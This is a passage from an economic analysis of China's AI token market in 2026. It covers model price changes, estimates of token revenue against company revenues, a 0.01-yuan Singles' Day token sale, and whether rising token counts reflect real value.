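Prices rose unevenly in 2026. Moonshot charges 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than triple the price of the previous version, according to Securities Daily's *词元涨价之后 谁在为AI付费？* (2026). DeepSeek introduced higher prices at busy hours for its V4 models, charging 27 yuan per million output tokens, up from 6, and 0.3 yuan for cached input, up from 0.025. Prices for small models and basic open models did not rise comparably.

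### What 140 trillion tokens would earn

At CAICT's average price of 13.46 yuan per million tokens, 140 trillion tokens would bring in about 1.9 billion yuan ($280 million) a day, or roughly 690 billion yuan ($100 billion) a year.

Few Chinese companies publish revenue that comes mainly from AI models. Two that do are Zhipu, with 724 million yuan in 2025, and MiniMax, with $79 million (about 550 million yuan). Their combined revenue for the year equals about 16 hours of the calculated amount. The comparison is unfair because they are fairly small and both prices and token use were lower in 2025. But even the NDA's token total for 2025 would have been worth about 143 billion yuan at 6.8 yuan per million tokens, more than 100 times the two companies' combined revenue.

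The calculation is also too high for the industry as a whole. At the same price, CAICT's 500 trillion tokens a day in June would bring in about 2.5 trillion yuan a year. CNNIC put China's core AI industry at just over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. Gordon calls turning tokens into profits the biggest unresolved question in Chinese AI, which suggests that companies aren't earning close to list price on every token.

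The next table shows how the answer changes with different assumptions. All the revenue figures are calculations.

| What is sold | Tokens a day | Yuan per million | Revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at CAICT's 2026 average | 140 trillion | 13.46 | 1.9 billion yuan |
| Everything, at the late-2025 average | 140 trillion | 6.8 | 950 million yuan |
| Everything, as long agent tasks at DeepSeek's peak prices | 140 trillion | 0.8–2.4 | 115–330 million yuan |
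| Business use of public clouds, December 2025 | 9.6 trillion | 6.8 | 65 million yuan |

Free and internal use probably accounts for most of the gap, because business use of public clouds was only about a tenth of the NDA's total in December 2025. Most of the rest went through companies' own apps, their internal systems or private machines, where nobody pays by the token. ByteDance may earn money from Doubao's free users, for instance by keeping them in its apps, but that income doesn't appear as token sales.

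Cached input lowers the price of the tokens that customers do pay for. In the earlier 30-step agent task, 551,000 of the 597,000 tokens are cached input, which the model has already processed. At DeepSeek's peak prices, these cached tokens cost about 0.17 yuan and the 12,000 output tokens cost 0.32 yuan. The other 34,000 tokens are new input, which would add at most 0.92 yuan if it costs no more than output. The task therefore costs between 0.5 and 1.4 yuan, or 0.8 to 2.4 yuan per million tokens, which is less than a fifth of CAICT's average.

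One heavy user's consumption suggests that real prices are closer to the lower range. The head of an AI company told The Paper that, at busy times, a single technician on a project uses 600 million to 1.2 billion tokens a day. At CAICT's average price, that would cost 8,000 to 16,000 yuan a day. At the agent-task prices, it would cost 500 to 2,800 yuan, which is still a lot but easier to believe. At that rate of use, fewer than 250,000 such technicians could account for all 140 trillion daily tokens.

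Discounts and flat subscriptions reduce revenue further. The same executive said model developers gave his company no discount on direct purchases, but that many offer businesses a subscription. A subscriber who uses the full allowance pays much less per token than one who uses little of it.

### The Singles' Day sale

One extreme discount came during China's Singles' Day shopping festival. On 2 November the livestream host Li Jiaqi sold the nearly 100,000 QwenWork subscriptions described earlier, with a total allowance of 2 trillion tokens, in half an hour. Each cost 0.01 yuan, according to 东方财富网's *双11不抢口红抢Token？* (2026) and DoNews' *从“囤纸巾”到“囤Token”，这届双11 Token火爆出圈*, so the whole sale brought in about 1,000 yuan.

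Two trillion tokens would have cost 27 million yuan at CAICT's average price. If all of China's 140 trillion daily tokens were sold at the price Li's viewers paid, they would bring in 70,000 yuan a day.

The sale was also small compared with national use. Two trillion tokens is about 20 minutes of use at the March rate, or less than six minutes at CAICT's June rate. The buyers had a month to use them, and many will probably use only part of their allowance.

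The Global Times editorial *When Singles' Day shoppers start stocking up on AI tokens* (2026) presents the sale of 2 trillion tokens as evidence that China now leads in new forms of consumption, but it leaves out the price of 0.01 yuan. A sale at that price shows that people will try an office assistant when it costs almost nothing. The number who renew at full price would be better evidence of demand.

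Other token sales are growing too, though from an unknown base. The shopping site Tmall reported that its token sales on 20 October, the first day of the festival, were up 450% on the previous month. Its token store had opened only on 3 September, so the earlier figure may have been very low.

Ordinary customers often don't buy tokens directly. The head of another AI company told The Paper that apps sell credits instead because users can't easily work out what a million tokens should cost. Tokens are therefore a "settlement unit" mostly for developers and businesses.

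### From more tokens to more value

The case for treating token use as a sign of value depends on three claims:

1. When models process more tokens, they do more work.
2. The extra work goes into something that people use.
3. What people get is worth more than it cost.

A higher token count doesn't necessarily mean more work was done. Agents that reread their files at every step add to the count without doing more work, and some models give longer answers than necessary. Switching to ByteDance's low-thinking setting cut output tokens by more than three-quarters, with no loss of value for a customer who found the shorter answers just as good.

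Cheap models can also push the count up. Suppose one model costs 15 yuan per million tokens and finishes a job with a million, while another costs 2 yuan per million but needs five attempts of a million tokens each. The second does the job for 10 yuan, so a sensible customer would choose it, and the token count would be five times as high for the same result. At CAICT's average prices, a Chinese model could use more than eight times as many tokens as a foreign one and still be cheaper.

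Managers can make the problem worse by rewarding token use. Zheng Weimin told Global Times that it would obviously be unreasonable to pay employees more for using more tokens, because high use doesn't necessarily produce good results. An employee paid this way could earn more by leaving an agent running overnight on a pointless task. The research firm Gartner reached a similar conclusion about AI companies. *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标* (Sun, 2026) calls token use a misleading indicator of market leadership that doesn't capture business value, efficiency or sustainability.

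Extra tokens can still be useful. A model that checks its own code uses more tokens but may make fewer mistakes, and a long agent task may produce a working program where a short chat would produce only advice. Waste alone could explain a thousandfold increase only if it had grown about as fast as the token count. More likely, useful work and waste both grew, in unknown proportions.

Software development provides some of the best evidence on whether extra work reaches users, because researchers can count both code and finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). With a 180% increase, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. Downloads also didn't keep pace, so the additional software apparently didn't reach a proportionally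 larger audience.

The gap may exist partly because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and these steps may not have sped up as much as writing the code. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing products or gone into private tools, and counts of releases and downloads would miss much of that benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports a more favourable result. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is evidence against the idea that AI was mostly adding bad code. But a proposed change is an intermediate product, and developers under orders to double their output may split their work into smaller changes.

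Both studies measure code, and neither result can be converted into a value per token. They suggest that AI produces real output, but that coding activity can grow much faster than the number of finished products. Token use is an even poorer indicator of finished products than coding activity, since an agent may process hundreds of thousands of tokens to change a few lines.

### What paying customers show

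The best reply to these objections is that businesses would not keep buying useless tokens. A company that pays by the token pays for any it wastes, and it can stop at any time. Token use also kept growing while CAICT's average price doubled, which strengthens this reply.

That is a problem for a common theory of the token economy. *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (欧阳日辉 and 黄芝萱, 2026) describes it as a cycle in which lower costs lead to lower prices, which lead to more use, which lowers costs again. In 2026 customers may instead have found AI more useful than before, which would support the official view. Or much of the growth may have been in free apps, where users never saw the new prices.

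Chen Xiaohua, of an institute under a Chinese mobile communications association, told Securities Daily that many users during the price war of 2024 and 2025 were only trying AI out, and that many calls never led to real business. He said the growth in 2026 came from companies that had built AI into their production processes. If he is right, much of the early growth in the official series is weak evidence of value, and the more recent growth is better evidence. But Chen gave no figures, and experimenting with agents can be expensive too.

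A purchase also shows only that the buyer expects the whole service to be worth its price. A company may pay for an agent that saves a day's work even if half the tokens are wasted. Subsidies weaken the evidence further. Nanjing plans to give AI companies, universities and research institutes vouchers that cover part of their spending on tokens. If a voucher covered half the bill, a buyer would need to expect only 50 yuan of benefit to justify buying 100 yuan of tokens.

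Investors are subsidising customers as well. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, mainly because of research spending. Its customers evidently thought the service was worth what they paid, but that was far less than the company spent developing and running its models.

The argument from paying customers covers only a small part of the national count, unless the share of tokens that businesses buy has risen sharply since December 2025. The company behind a free app pays for the tokens, so continued use shows that the company expects some return and that users find the app worth their time. Revenue figures miss the benefit to these users, such as a student who comes to understand a maths problem. But free users have no reason to care whether an answer takes 500 tokens or 50,000.
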